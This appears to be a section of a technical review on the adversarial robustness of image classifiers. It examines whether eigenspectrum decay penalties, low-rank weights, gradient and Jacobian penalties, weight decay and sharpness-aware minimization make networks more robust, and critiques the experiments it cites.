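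A penalty that imposes a decay rate changes the spectrum by changing the weights, which also determine the Jacobian, so a rise in robustness could come from either the spectrum or the Jacobian. A failure is easier to interpret, because if the layer reaches the intended spectrum and the network is no more robust, that spectrum is not enough to improve robustness.

### A penalty toward 1/n

Nassar and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with the following penalty on a layer of N units:

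$$R=\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n\ge 10}\left[\Big(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\Big)^2+\max\Big(0,\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\Big)\right],\qquad \gamma_n=\frac{10\,\lambda_{10}}{n}.$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and γₙ is the target for the n-th eigenvalue, taken from a 1/n curve that passes through the tenth eigenvalue. The penalty leaves out the first nine eigenvalues because the spectrum of mouse visual cortex followed a power law only from about the tenth onward. The squared term penalizes deviations in both directions, and the other term adds a further penalty when an eigenvalue is too large. Slow decay is therefore penalized more than fast decay: an eigenvalue 50% above its target incurs a penalty of 0.75, and one 50% below incurs 0.25.

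Computing the eigenvalues of a large layer at every training step would take too long. Nassar and colleagues instead computed the eigenvectors once per pass through the training set and measured the variance along those fixed directions on each batch. This works only if the weights change slowly, so they used a small learning rate. Each batch also had to contain 1.5 times as many images as the widest layer had units. MNIST is simple enough to learn under these restrictions.

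They tried three values of β, showed the best one in their main results, and trained each network from three random seeds. They attacked the networks with the one-step method and 40-step projected gradient descent, both with an L-infinity budget.

In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalized spectrum followed 1/n closely. The network was significantly more robust to both attacks than a standard one, even though it was trained without adversarial examples. Its robustness was still far below that of the best methods. The penalty also made the hidden layer's representation higher-dimensional, in that it took many more directions to account for 90% of the variance.

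### Which layers have to change

The theorem about smooth codes treats the network up to a given layer as one function of the image. If the theorem were the whole explanation, the spectra of earlier layers wouldn't matter once the last hidden layer had the right spectrum. Nassar and colleagues tested this on a perceptron with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, and on a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

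In the perceptron, penalizing only the last hidden layer had no effect on robustness. Penalizing all three layers made the network more robust, although the eigenspectra of the earlier layers moved toward 1/n decay without reaching it. In the convolutional network, penalizing the last hidden layer alone raised robustness, and extending the penalty to the other layers added little. The paper doesn't explain why the two architectures differ.

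In another experiment, Nassar and colleagues whitened the activations of the perceptron's middle layer, transforming them so that every direction had the same variance and the spectrum was flat. This made the network less robust. They then added the penalty to the last hidden layer, which gave that layer's spectrum a 1/n tail but did not restore the lost robustness.

They interpret this as evidence that a bad spectrum in the middle of a network does harm that later layers can't repair. But whitening also makes a layer more sensitive. It divides the activity along each direction by its standard deviation, so it amplifies a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 a hundredfold, along with anything an attacker adds in that direction. Later layers could shrink that direction again, but training on clean images does little to make them do so. The damage could therefore come from the flat spectrum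 or from the larger Jacobian.

Nassar and colleagues conclude that networks with a 1/n spectrum are robust but that robust networks need not have one. The first claim is too strong for their results. The whitened perceptron had a 1/n tail in its last hidden layer and was still fragile, and penalizing that layer in the unwhitened perceptron did not make it more robust. At most, the results suggest that a 1/n spectrum in one layer helps when the earlier layers are also close to 1/n.

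### Other exponents

Some accounts of the theory, such as *Exploring mechanisms of Neural Robustness* (2024), treat a particular power law as the best balance between accuracy and robustness. An experiment with a single target can't show whether 1/n is better than any other decay. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different spectral representations in optimized artificial neural networks and brains*, therefore varied the target. Their penalty is

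$$\beta\,|\alpha-\alpha_{\text{target}}|,$$

where α is the layer's fitted decay exponent. The targets ranged from 0.6 to 5, and β was either 0.1 or 1. This penalty constrains the spectrum less than the one that Nassar and colleagues used, because a curved spectrum can have the same fitted slope as a straight one.

| Network and images | Exponents with the best clean accuracy | Exponents with the best robustness | L-infinity budget |
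|---|---|---|---|
| One dense hidden layer, MNIST | about 3 | robustness rises with α | 0.05 |
| Three dense hidden layers, MNIST | about 2.4 | about 2 | 0.05 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | low values | no clear peak | 0.1 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | below 1 | broad peak around 3 | 0.01 |

In the dense networks, exponents of 2 to 3 gave better accuracy and robustness than an exponent of 1. In the convolutional network for CIFAR-10, accuracy and robustness conflicted. According to the paper's abstract, low exponents gave the best robustness for the convolutional network on MNIST, but the results section describes no pronounced maximum, and the strong penalty helped only against the multi-step attack.

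Gerum and colleagues chose each attack budget to roughly halve the network's accuracy. For CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.01 was enough, which is about 2.5/255 and less than a third of the usual budget. All the networks are therefore fragile by current standards, including those at the peak around 3.

One result for the single-layer network supports a direct role for α. When the weak penalty left α at the same value as in an unpenalized network, the two networks were equally robust. But at a given measured α, the strong penalty generally gave more robustness than the weak one, so some other effect of the penalty must also contribute.

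Gerum and colleagues suggest that an α near 1 may not cause good performance. Networks that learn a task well may end up with α near 1 even if forcing a network's α to 1 does not help it. The researchers speculate that a brain has many tasks and benefits from a high-dimensional code, whereas a classifier needs only the few features that separate its classes.

*Why all roads don't lead to Rome*, by Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025), offers some support for this idea. They trained a ResNet-18 on photographs without labels, and its spectrum followed a power law. Further training to classify the photographs made the network more accurate, but a power law no longer fitted the spectrum well. The same happened when they trained it to classify CIFAR-10 images. They expect a classifier's variance to stay substantial along the directions required for its task, then drop sharply.

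Penalizing deviation from a single exponent may therefore work against the spectrum that classification itself produces. A single exponent is also a less natural target than it once seemed. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) cites the two power laws that Pospisil and Pillow found in mouse cortex as support for an exponent that varies along the spectrum.

### Penalizing correlated units

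Schaeffer and colleagues tried to control dimension and smoothness separately. They trained their small CIFAR-10 network with two penalties, one on the covariance between different units of the last hidden layer and one on the Jacobian, each at four strengths, including zero. They then attacked each network with 3,000 adversarial images generated by projected gradient descent.

The covariance penalty should flatten the spectrum, because correlations between units concentrate variance in fewer directions. As expected, it lowered α, which fell below 1. It also lowered the eigenvalues overall, since shrinking all activations is another way to reduce covariance.

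The highest accuracy under attack came from a network with the weakest nonzero covariance penalty and no Jacobian penalty. The paper reports no repeated runs, so this combination may have come first by chance. Still, networks with α below 1 were sometimes more robust than networks with α above 1 and sometimes less. If slow decay were a major cause of fragility, the networks with α below 1 should have been consistently less robust.

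The Jacobian penalty had no visible effect on robustness, but Schaeffer and colleagues warn that they did not penalize the Jacobian's size directly. To save computation, they summed each column of the Jacobian and penalized the size of the resulting sums. A column contains the responses of all units to one pixel, so responses of opposite sign cancel. If one unit changes by +10 and another by −10, they add nothing to the penalty, even though both are sensitive to that pixel.

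If the code matches the formula in the paper, the flaw is even more serious, because the penalty did nothing. The formula applies the penalty to the network's predicted class probabilities, which always add up to 1, so the sum of their derivatives with respect to any pixel is zero. Whether or not the code matches the formula, the experiment is no evidence against the importance of smoothness.

### Training one layer at a time

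Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed how the layers learn instead of penalizing their spectra. They trained perceptrons with up to eight hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST. Each layer had its own classifier with fixed random weights and learned only from that classifier's errors. The decay exponent was below 1 in the first layer and increased with depth, and deeper layers kept more of their accuracy under random noise and one-step attacks.

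This pattern fits the idea that faster decay protects a layer, but depth changes many things besides α. The attacks are also unusual because Jiang and colleagues perturbed the input to each layer separately, so only the first layer faced changes to the image. The first layer receives 784 pixels, while later layers receive 200 activations. If the weights have the same average size, changing every input by ε can therefore shift a unit's weighted sum about four times as far in the first layer. Activations in deeper layers may also be larger, which would make the same ε a smaller relative change.

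Even in this setting, α and robustness did not always rise and fall together. As random noise grew stronger, accuracy and α fell together almost linearly in the first three layers. Under the one-step attack, the relationship was not monotonic. On clean images, accuracy peaked at the second layer and then dropped slightly while α kept rising.

*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* also trains its networks layer by layer. The spectra of these GAL networks decayed faster in the tail than those of ordinary networks. The loss compares the average distance between images of different classes with the average distance between images of the same class, and pulls the ratio toward a target slightly above 1. Over ten runs on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, the GAL networks withstood one-step attacks and random noise better than networks trained in the usual way.

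The loss contains no term for the eigenvalues, so the steeper tail is a by-product, as it is in adversarial training. The method changes the spectrum and improves robustness together, and any of the three causal explanations could account for that.

### Penalizing sensitivity directly

A bound from Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, shows what does limit an attack. Suppose an image's activations in the penultimate layer lie a distance m from the boundary between its class and another. Then the smallest perturbation that carries the image into the other class has an L2 length of at least

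$$\frac{m}{\max \|J\|},$$

where ‖J‖ is the largest singular value of the layer's Jacobian and the maximum covers all inputs the attacker can reach. If m is 5 and no small step can move the activations more than 10 times its own length, the attacker needs a perturbation of at least 0.5. Multiplying all activations by ten changes neither the ratio nor the guarantee. The eigenvalues of the activations don't appear in the bound. They can matter only if they go along with a larger margin or a smaller Jacobian.

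The "spectral" in that paper's title refers to the singular values of the weights. Yang and colleagues penalize the largest singular value of each hidden layer's weight matrix, because the product of these values limits the Jacobian. On MNIST, with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, this increased the average distance to the nearest misclassified image they could find. A penalty that also covered the final classifier increased this distance less and reduced accuracy more. The network was still more robust when they replaced the classifier with one fitted to the frozen activations without any penalty, so the protection came from the hidden layer.

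Nassar and colleagues compared their spectral penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, whose strength they took from *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019). Networks trained with the gradient penalty were more robust to both attacks than spectrally penalized ones, but their spectra did not follow 1/n, so a 1/n spectrum is not necessary for robustness. Their advantage shrank against random noise, and the spectrally penalized networks did better among the convolutional ones.

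The spectra of the gradient-penalized networks appear to decay faster than 1/n. If smoothness also steepens spectra, these spectra should decay faster than those of standard networks too, but Nassar and colleagues do not report the exponents needed to check this.

Gradient penalties also work on harder tasks. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applied a Jacobian penalty to networks that had already finished ordinary training. It found that this made them more robust on CIFAR-10 and other small-image datasets, and that combining the penalty with adversarial training helped further. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) came within about five percentage points of adversarial training in less than half the training time.

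The best result so far is on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a Swin transformer on only unattacked images, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute loss gradients over all pixels (*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*). The table shows the model's accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
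|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 56.1% |

The penalty gives about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training for about 63% of the computation. It works because an attacker who moves every pixel by ε raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, as long as the loss is close to linear. The penalty therefore approximates the effect of the attack, so it is not fully independent of adversarial training, but it isolates one effect of that training, a small gradient at each clean image.

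How well the gradient penalty works depends heavily on the activation function. In a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, whose gradients jump whenever a unit switches on or off, training could not minimize the penalty. Clean accuracy fell sharply, and robustness hardly rose. After Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function, the same penalty did almost as well as adversarial training. Earlier studies that found gradient penalties much weaker may have tested them on unsuitable networks.

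These results strongly support the link from smoothness to robustness. They don't show whether smoothness also changes the eigenspectrum, because none of these gradient-penalty studies on larger tasks reports one. Measuring α in each layer of the three Swin transformers would help answer this. If the gradient penalty shifts the spectra in the same way as adversarial training, smoothness probably produces both the robustness and the spectral change. If the spectra stay close to those of the standard network, adversarial training must change them in some other way.

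### Why the changes go in opposite directions

The experiments disagree about which change of spectrum accompanies robustness.

| Study | Network | Change in decay | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, adversarial training | ResNets, ImageNet | slightly faster, still below 1/n | rose |
| Nassar and colleagues, penalty | one hidden layer, MNIST | slower, toward 1/n | rose |
| Gerum and colleagues, penalty | dense layers, MNIST | α raised to 2 or 3 | rose |
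| Schaeffer and colleagues, penalty | small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | slower, α below 1 | no consistent change |

The first two rows need not conflict, because the networks started on opposite sides of 1/n. The exponents of the ImageNet ResNets were well below 1, partly because the measurement counted every image position separately. A dense layer has no positions, and the standard MNIST network had its variance in far fewer directions than a 1/n spectrum would give. Moving toward 1/n therefore increases the number of directions in the MNIST network and reduces it in the ResNets. In a layer of 1,000 units whose eigenvalues follow a power law exactly, 90% of the variance lies in 6 directions when α is 2, 473 when α is 1 and 815 when α is 0.5.

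Kong and colleagues suggest that penalizing slow decay could make ImageNet networks more robust, and cite work by Nassar and colleagues as progress in that direction. But in Nassar and colleagues' single-layer MNIST network, the penalty improved robustness while slowing the decay. This result is not evidence that faster decay would help a network whose spectrum initially decays more slowly than 1/n.

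Gerum and colleagues also trained a layer of 2,000 units on MNIST, but found that robustness kept rising as α went past 1. Different starting points can't explain this result. The two experiments differ in activation function, batch normalization and how they constrain the spectrum. One prescribes every eigenvalue from the tenth onward, while the other prescribes only a fitted slope. Both penalties made the network more robust even though they aimed for different spectra. A likely reason is that both made the layer less sensitive.

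Suppose a linear layer's tenth eigenvalue is 1 and its hundredth is 0.001. The 1/n target for the hundredth is then 0.1. Training could meet it by making the hundredth eigenvalue a hundred times larger, which makes the layer ten times as sensitive along that direction. It could also lower the tenth eigenvalue to 0.01 and leave the hundredth alone, which makes the layer a tenth as sensitive along the tenth direction. Both changes slow the decay but have opposite effects on sensitivity. A penalty toward faster decay could likewise lower the hundredth eigenvalue or raise the tenth. The change in α alone is not enough to tell how the eigenvalues changed.

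### How far to trust the attacks

Most of the evidence for spectral penalties comes from tests with weak attacks. Even a ten-step attack can overstate robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 40.0% under such an attack and 35.0% under AutoAttack. Neither Nassar and colleagues nor Gerum and colleagues used AutoAttack.

Their multi-step attacks may also be weaker than standard attacks with the same number of steps. Projected gradient descent with an L-infinity budget normally moves every pixel by a fixed amount at each step, but both papers give a formula that moves each pixel by 0.01 times its gradient. If the code follows the formula, 40 steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4 times its average gradient, so a pixel needs an average gradient of at least 0.125 to use up a budget of 0.05. Gradients are often far smaller than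 this on images that a network classifies confidently. The attack would then barely change those images, and any penalty that shrank the gradients would look like a good defence.

The measured benefit of a defence can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) added noise to a network's activations and compared noise that is correlated between units with independent noise of equal size in every unit. Under a strong gradient-based attack, mean performance was 0.55 with correlated noise, 0.24 with independent noise and 0.00 with none. Under Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients, the advantage of correlated noise was much smaller and appeared only at the largest budget. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from the noise making gradients less useful to the first attack.

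A better experiment would cross a spectral penalty with a working Jacobian penalty, as Schaeffer and colleagues set out to do, and attack every network with AutoAttack. It would compare networks with different exponents but the same margin and sensitivity, both measured relative to the spread of their activations. If the spectrum itself protects a network, those networks should still differ in robustness.

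## Reducing rank without adversarial training

A penalty on the decay exponent changes the shape of a layer's whole spectrum. Researchers have also removed directions from the layer, for example by giving it low-rank weights, and then tested the network against adversarial attacks. Removing directions made networks more robust in some studies and more fragile in others.

### How weight rank limits activation rank

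In a linear layer, the activations are h = Wx, and their covariance matrix is

$$C_h = W C_x W^{\top},$$

where C_x is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. The rank of C_h can't exceed the rank of W. If W has 1,000 rows but rank 20, the activations vary in at most 20 dimensions.

The participation ratio depends less directly on the weights. Suppose W stretches one input direction tenfold and leaves another unchanged, and the inputs have variance 0.01 along the stretched direction and 1 along the other. W has a stable rank of only 1.01, but the activations have variance 1 along both directions, so their participation ratio is 2.

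With a nonlinearity, even the exact rank of the activations can exceed the rank of the weights. Suppose two ReLU units receive x and −x, where x is drawn from a standard Gaussian. The weights have rank 1, so the inputs to the ReLU lie on a line. The ReLU bends this line into an L shape, which gives the covariance matrix of the activations two nonzero eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 1.64. With biases, each unit can bend the line at a different point, so activations that depend on one number can span as many dimensions as there are units.

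The Jacobian of a ReLU layer with respect to its inputs has at most the rank of the weight matrix W. This is because a ReLU either passes or blocks a small change in each unit, so the Jacobian is W with some rows set to zero. If W has rank 20, an attacker has at most 20 independent input directions that change the layer's output. This helps against random noise, most of which falls in other directions. But an attacker needs only one direction, so the largest singular value matters more than the number of nonzero ones.

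### Low-rank weights as a defence

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* that low-rank, sparse weights help make adversarially trained networks robust. They measure rank by dividing a matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values). For k equal singular values, this ratio is √k, while the entropy-based effective rank is k, so their figures are not comparable with effective ranks.

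Two networks that had finished standard training were trained further on adversarial examples with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. One was a perceptron for MNIST with five hidden layers of 20 units, and the other was a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. In the perceptron, adversarial training made the first weight matrix clearly sparser and lower in rank. In the convolutional network, it made the first two layers sparser but lowered the rank of the second only slightly.

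Langenberg and colleagues then trained networks without adversarial examples and added a penalty on some of the weight matrices:

$$\lambda_1\|W\|_1+\lambda_*\|W\|_*$$

The left-hand term, the sum of the absolute weights, promotes sparse matrices, and the nuclear norm on the right promotes low rank. In the convolutional network, Langenberg and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty fixed and raised the nuclear-norm penalty on the second layer. Fewer attacks succeeded as this penalty grew, but clean accuracy also fell, from 89.2% without it to 84.0% at its strongest. Multi-step adversarial training made the network more robust than these penalties did, with a clean accuracy of 86.4%. They conclude that sparsity and low rank do not fully explain why adversarial training works.

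Their perceptron also shows that low rank isn't enough to make a network robust. Its first layer has 20 units and 784 inputs, so an attacker has at most 20 useful directions in pixel space, even without any penalty. Yet attacks changed the standard network's predictions on nearly all the images it had classified correctly.

A theorem in the paper gives a condition under which lower rank does improve robustness. Suppose every image lies in a subspace and a linear classifier scores images as w·x. Projecting w onto the subspace leaves every score the same, but removes the part of w that only an attacker could use. For example, if w = (3, 4) and the second coordinate of every image is 0, the projection gives (3, 0). An L2 attack of size ε can then move the score by at most 3ε instead of 5ε, and an L-infinity attack by at most 3ε instead of 7ε.

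The benefit depends on the norm that bounds the attack. Projecting the weight vector (1, 0, 0) onto the line through (2, 1, 1) gives (2/3, 1/3, 1/3). The projected vector is shorter, which helps against L2 attacks, but the absolute values of its entries sum to 4/3 instead of 1, which makes L-infinity attacks more damaging. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the projected weights to be at least as sparse as the original ones.

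This projection leaves the eigenspectrum of clean activations unchanged, as does shrinking the weights of an always-black pixel. The theorem therefore supports low-rank weights, but not low-rank activations.

### Low-rank weights as a weakness

Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that concentrating a layer's weights in a few directions makes those directions dangerously sensitive. The definition of stable rank shows why this might happen. Rearranged, it says that

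$$\sigma_1 = \frac{\|W\|_F}{\sqrt{\text{stable rank}}},$$

where σ₁ is the largest singular value and ‖W‖_F the Frobenius norm. Suppose a matrix has a Frobenius norm of 20. If it has 400 equal singular values, each is 1. If it has only four, each is 10, and the layer can stretch a perturbation ten times as far.

Barsbey and colleagues bound σ₁ in terms of how well the k largest singular values approximate the whole matrix:

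$$\sigma_1 \le \frac{1-s}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\|W\|_F$$

Here h is the width of the layer, s is the share of the sum of singular values outside the top k, and t is the relative drop from the largest singular value to the k-th. The bound is exact in the example with 400 equal values, but with four it gives 100, ten times the true value.

Multiplying such bounds over the layers would greatly overstate the network's sensitivity, because a direction that one layer amplifies may have little effect on the next. Barsbey and colleagues therefore correct for how well the leading directions of neighbouring layers line up. In a network with two hidden layers of varying rank, the resulting bound correlated with the actual rise in loss under attack (0.947), though it was about ten times too large. An upper bound can't prove that a network is fragile, so the case against low rank depends on experiments.

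Barsbey and colleagues ran the most controlled of these experiments, using a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 400 units, trained on MNIST with a nuclear-norm penalty. At every step, they rescaled the hidden layer to keep the weights' Frobenius norm fixed. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack dropped sharply, and the perturbations aligned more closely with the leading singular directions and shifted the activations more relative to the size of the clean activations.

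In a similar network for CIFAR-10, attacks on 100 images used all 20 leading singular directions without the penalty but concentrated on a few with it. On one image, projected gradient descent settled on the strongest direction by its sixth step. An attack that used only the network's outputs needed about 200 steps to find the sensitive directions.

Robustness also fell as rank decreased when Barsbey and colleagues built CIFAR-10 networks from low-rank factors, including a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed norm. Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall, but those with lower rank were still less robust than those with higher rank.

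Penalties that concentrate the weights in a few neurons also reduced robustness. These penalties tend to lower rank, since a matrix with k nonzero rows has a rank of at most k. In one experiment with a Swin transformer fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers, robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255 fell from 38.4% to 8.3% as the penalty grew, while clean accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 87.5%.

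### One penalty with opposite results

Both groups applied a nuclear-norm penalty to fully connected networks on MNIST, but one found that it increased robustness and the other found that it reduced robustness. An important difference between the experiments is whether the weights could shrink.

Gradient descent on the nuclear norm lowers every nonzero singular value at the same rate. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5, and the penalty takes 0.5 off each. The new values are 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so the rank drops from 3 to 2 and the largest singular value drops by 17%. Rescaling the matrix to its original Frobenius norm changes the values to about 3.14, 0.63 and 0. The rank is still 2, but the largest singular value is now 5% higher than at the start.

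Langenberg and colleagues let the weights shrink, so their penalty could reduce sensitivity as well as rank. Barsbey and colleagues fixed the Frobenius norm, so their penalty could fall only if the singular values became more concentrated. Their experiment is therefore the better test of low rank itself.

But the scale of the weights can't be the whole explanation. In a ReLU network without biases, such as the one with 400 hidden units, rescaling a layer after training multiplies all class scores by the same factor, so it changes no prediction. The fixed norm must therefore have affected robustness by changing what the network learned. The two groups' networks also differed in width and activation function, and Langenberg and colleagues combined the nuclear norm with a sparsity penalty in most of their networks.

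Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that compression can improve robustness as well as harm it. It can help by shrinking the weights, reducing the alignment between layers, or making the network insensitive to directions in which natural images don't vary, as in the projection theorem. They saw signs of both effects with a penalty that shrank the weights and concentrated them in fewer neurons. Robustness rose slightly when this penalty was very weak, then fell as it grew stronger.

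### Weight decay in vision transformers

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, can also lower the rank of activations. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay and counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in a 384-dimensional representation. They also repeated their test of how well the overlaps between class directions predict an attack's effect on the scores of other classes.

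| Weight decay | Directions for 95% of the variance | Correlation between predicted and actual changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that standard regularization may create vulnerabilities. But the table doesn't include the size of the overlaps or robust accuracy, and a high correlation doesn't mean that more attacks succeed.

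Neural collapse can explain part of the drop in dimension, since a fully collapsed network with ten classes needs nine directions to reach 95%. But it can't explain the high correlations, because in the symmetric arrangement of class means, every other class overlaps equally with the original class and the target, so the predicted change in its score is zero. The high correlations suggest that the class directions were unevenly spaced, as does needing only six directions to reach 95%.

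Stevinson and colleagues did measure robust accuracy for networks with an explicit narrow layer, at an L-infinity budget of 2/255. The table combines these results with the average overlap between class directions in matching networks, measured as the absolute cosine of the angle between the directions.

| Units in the narrow layer | Average overlap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
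| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |

The overlap grew fivefold while robust accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points. Robust accuracy rose as a share of clean accuracy, from about 15% to 20%. So in these transformers, reducing the rank of the last representation neither protected the network nor did much additional harm. Weight decay might have a different effect because it acts on every layer and also shrinks the weights.

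### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowers rank without any penalty on it. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Each training step has two parts:

1. Move the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
2. Compute the gradient there, and use it to update the original weights.

The procedure resembles adversarial training, but the perturbation applies to the weights instead of the image.

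Andriushchenko and colleagues counted the directions needed to explain 99% of the variance in representations at several depths. In four vision transformers and an MLP-Mixer (a network that uses neither convolution nor attention), SAM reduced the count by 7% to 35% halfway through the network and by 3% to 11% in the last block. The count rose only in the MLP-Mixer at three-quarters of its depth, from 301 to 477.

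In ResNet-18s, the feature rank in the third of four block groups kept falling as ρ increased, but test error fell and then rose. Imposing low-rank features directly did not improve accuracy on natural images. Even for clean accuracy, low rank seems to be a by-product of SAM rather than the reason it helps. In a two-layer network, Andriushchenko and colleagues traced the drop in rank to units that SAM had switched off entirely.

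These experiments measured clean accuracy, not accuracy under attack, so they don't show whether the lower rank came with robustness. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention an almost identical method that improves robust accuracy on new images, but that method is added to adversarial training.

There is a reason to expect some robustness from SAM that has nothing to do with rank. If an attacker adds δ to an image x, the first layer's response changes by Wδ. Adding the following matrix to the weights has exactly the same effect on that image:

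$$E = \frac{(W\delta)\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}$$

The size of E is ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖, which is small because ‖x‖ is large for an image with thousands of pixel values. A network that tolerates small weight changes should therefore tolerate some small image changes too. The protection is limited because SAM applies one weight change to a whole batch, whereas an attacker chooses a new δ for every image. If SAM networks proved more robust, researchers would still have to separate this effect from the effect of lower rank.

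### Removing one direction out of two

Whether lower rank helps depends on which direction disappears. Suppose each image has a coarse feature of +1 or −1 and a fine feature of +0.1 or −0.1. The sign of each feature matches the label (+1 or −1) on 90% of images, and the two features' errors are independent within each class. A linear layer passes the coarse feature unchanged and multiplies the fine one by ten, so both of its units have variance 1. The classifier multiplies the coarse activation by 1.1, adds the fine one, and predicts the sign of the sum.

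The table shows what happens when we remove either unit and an attacker may make changes with an L2 length of up to 0.15.

| Features kept | Participation ratio of activations | Largest singular value of weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.42 | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Coarse only | 1 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Fine only | 1 | 10 | 90% | 0% |

With both features, the attacker can move the sum by about 1.5. On 81% of images, both features match the label and the sum is 2.1 from zero, so the attacker can't change the answer. With only one feature, the activation is 1 from zero, and the attacker can move it by 0.15 if the feature is coarse or 1.5 if it is fine.

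The two reduced layers have the same eigenspectrum and clean accuracy, but only removing the fine feature takes away the variance that the attack exploited. Removing the coarse feature leaves that variance in place and takes away the part of the sum that the attacker could hardly change.

Which of these happens depends on how rank is reduced. The usual low-rank approximation of a weight matrix discards the smallest singular values, so here it would discard the coarse feature (singular value 1) and keep the fine one (singular value 10). A nuclear-norm penalty also pushes the smaller singular value to zero first, unless the training loss prevents it. Adversarial training would instead penalize the fine feature, because it is the one a small perturbation can reverse.
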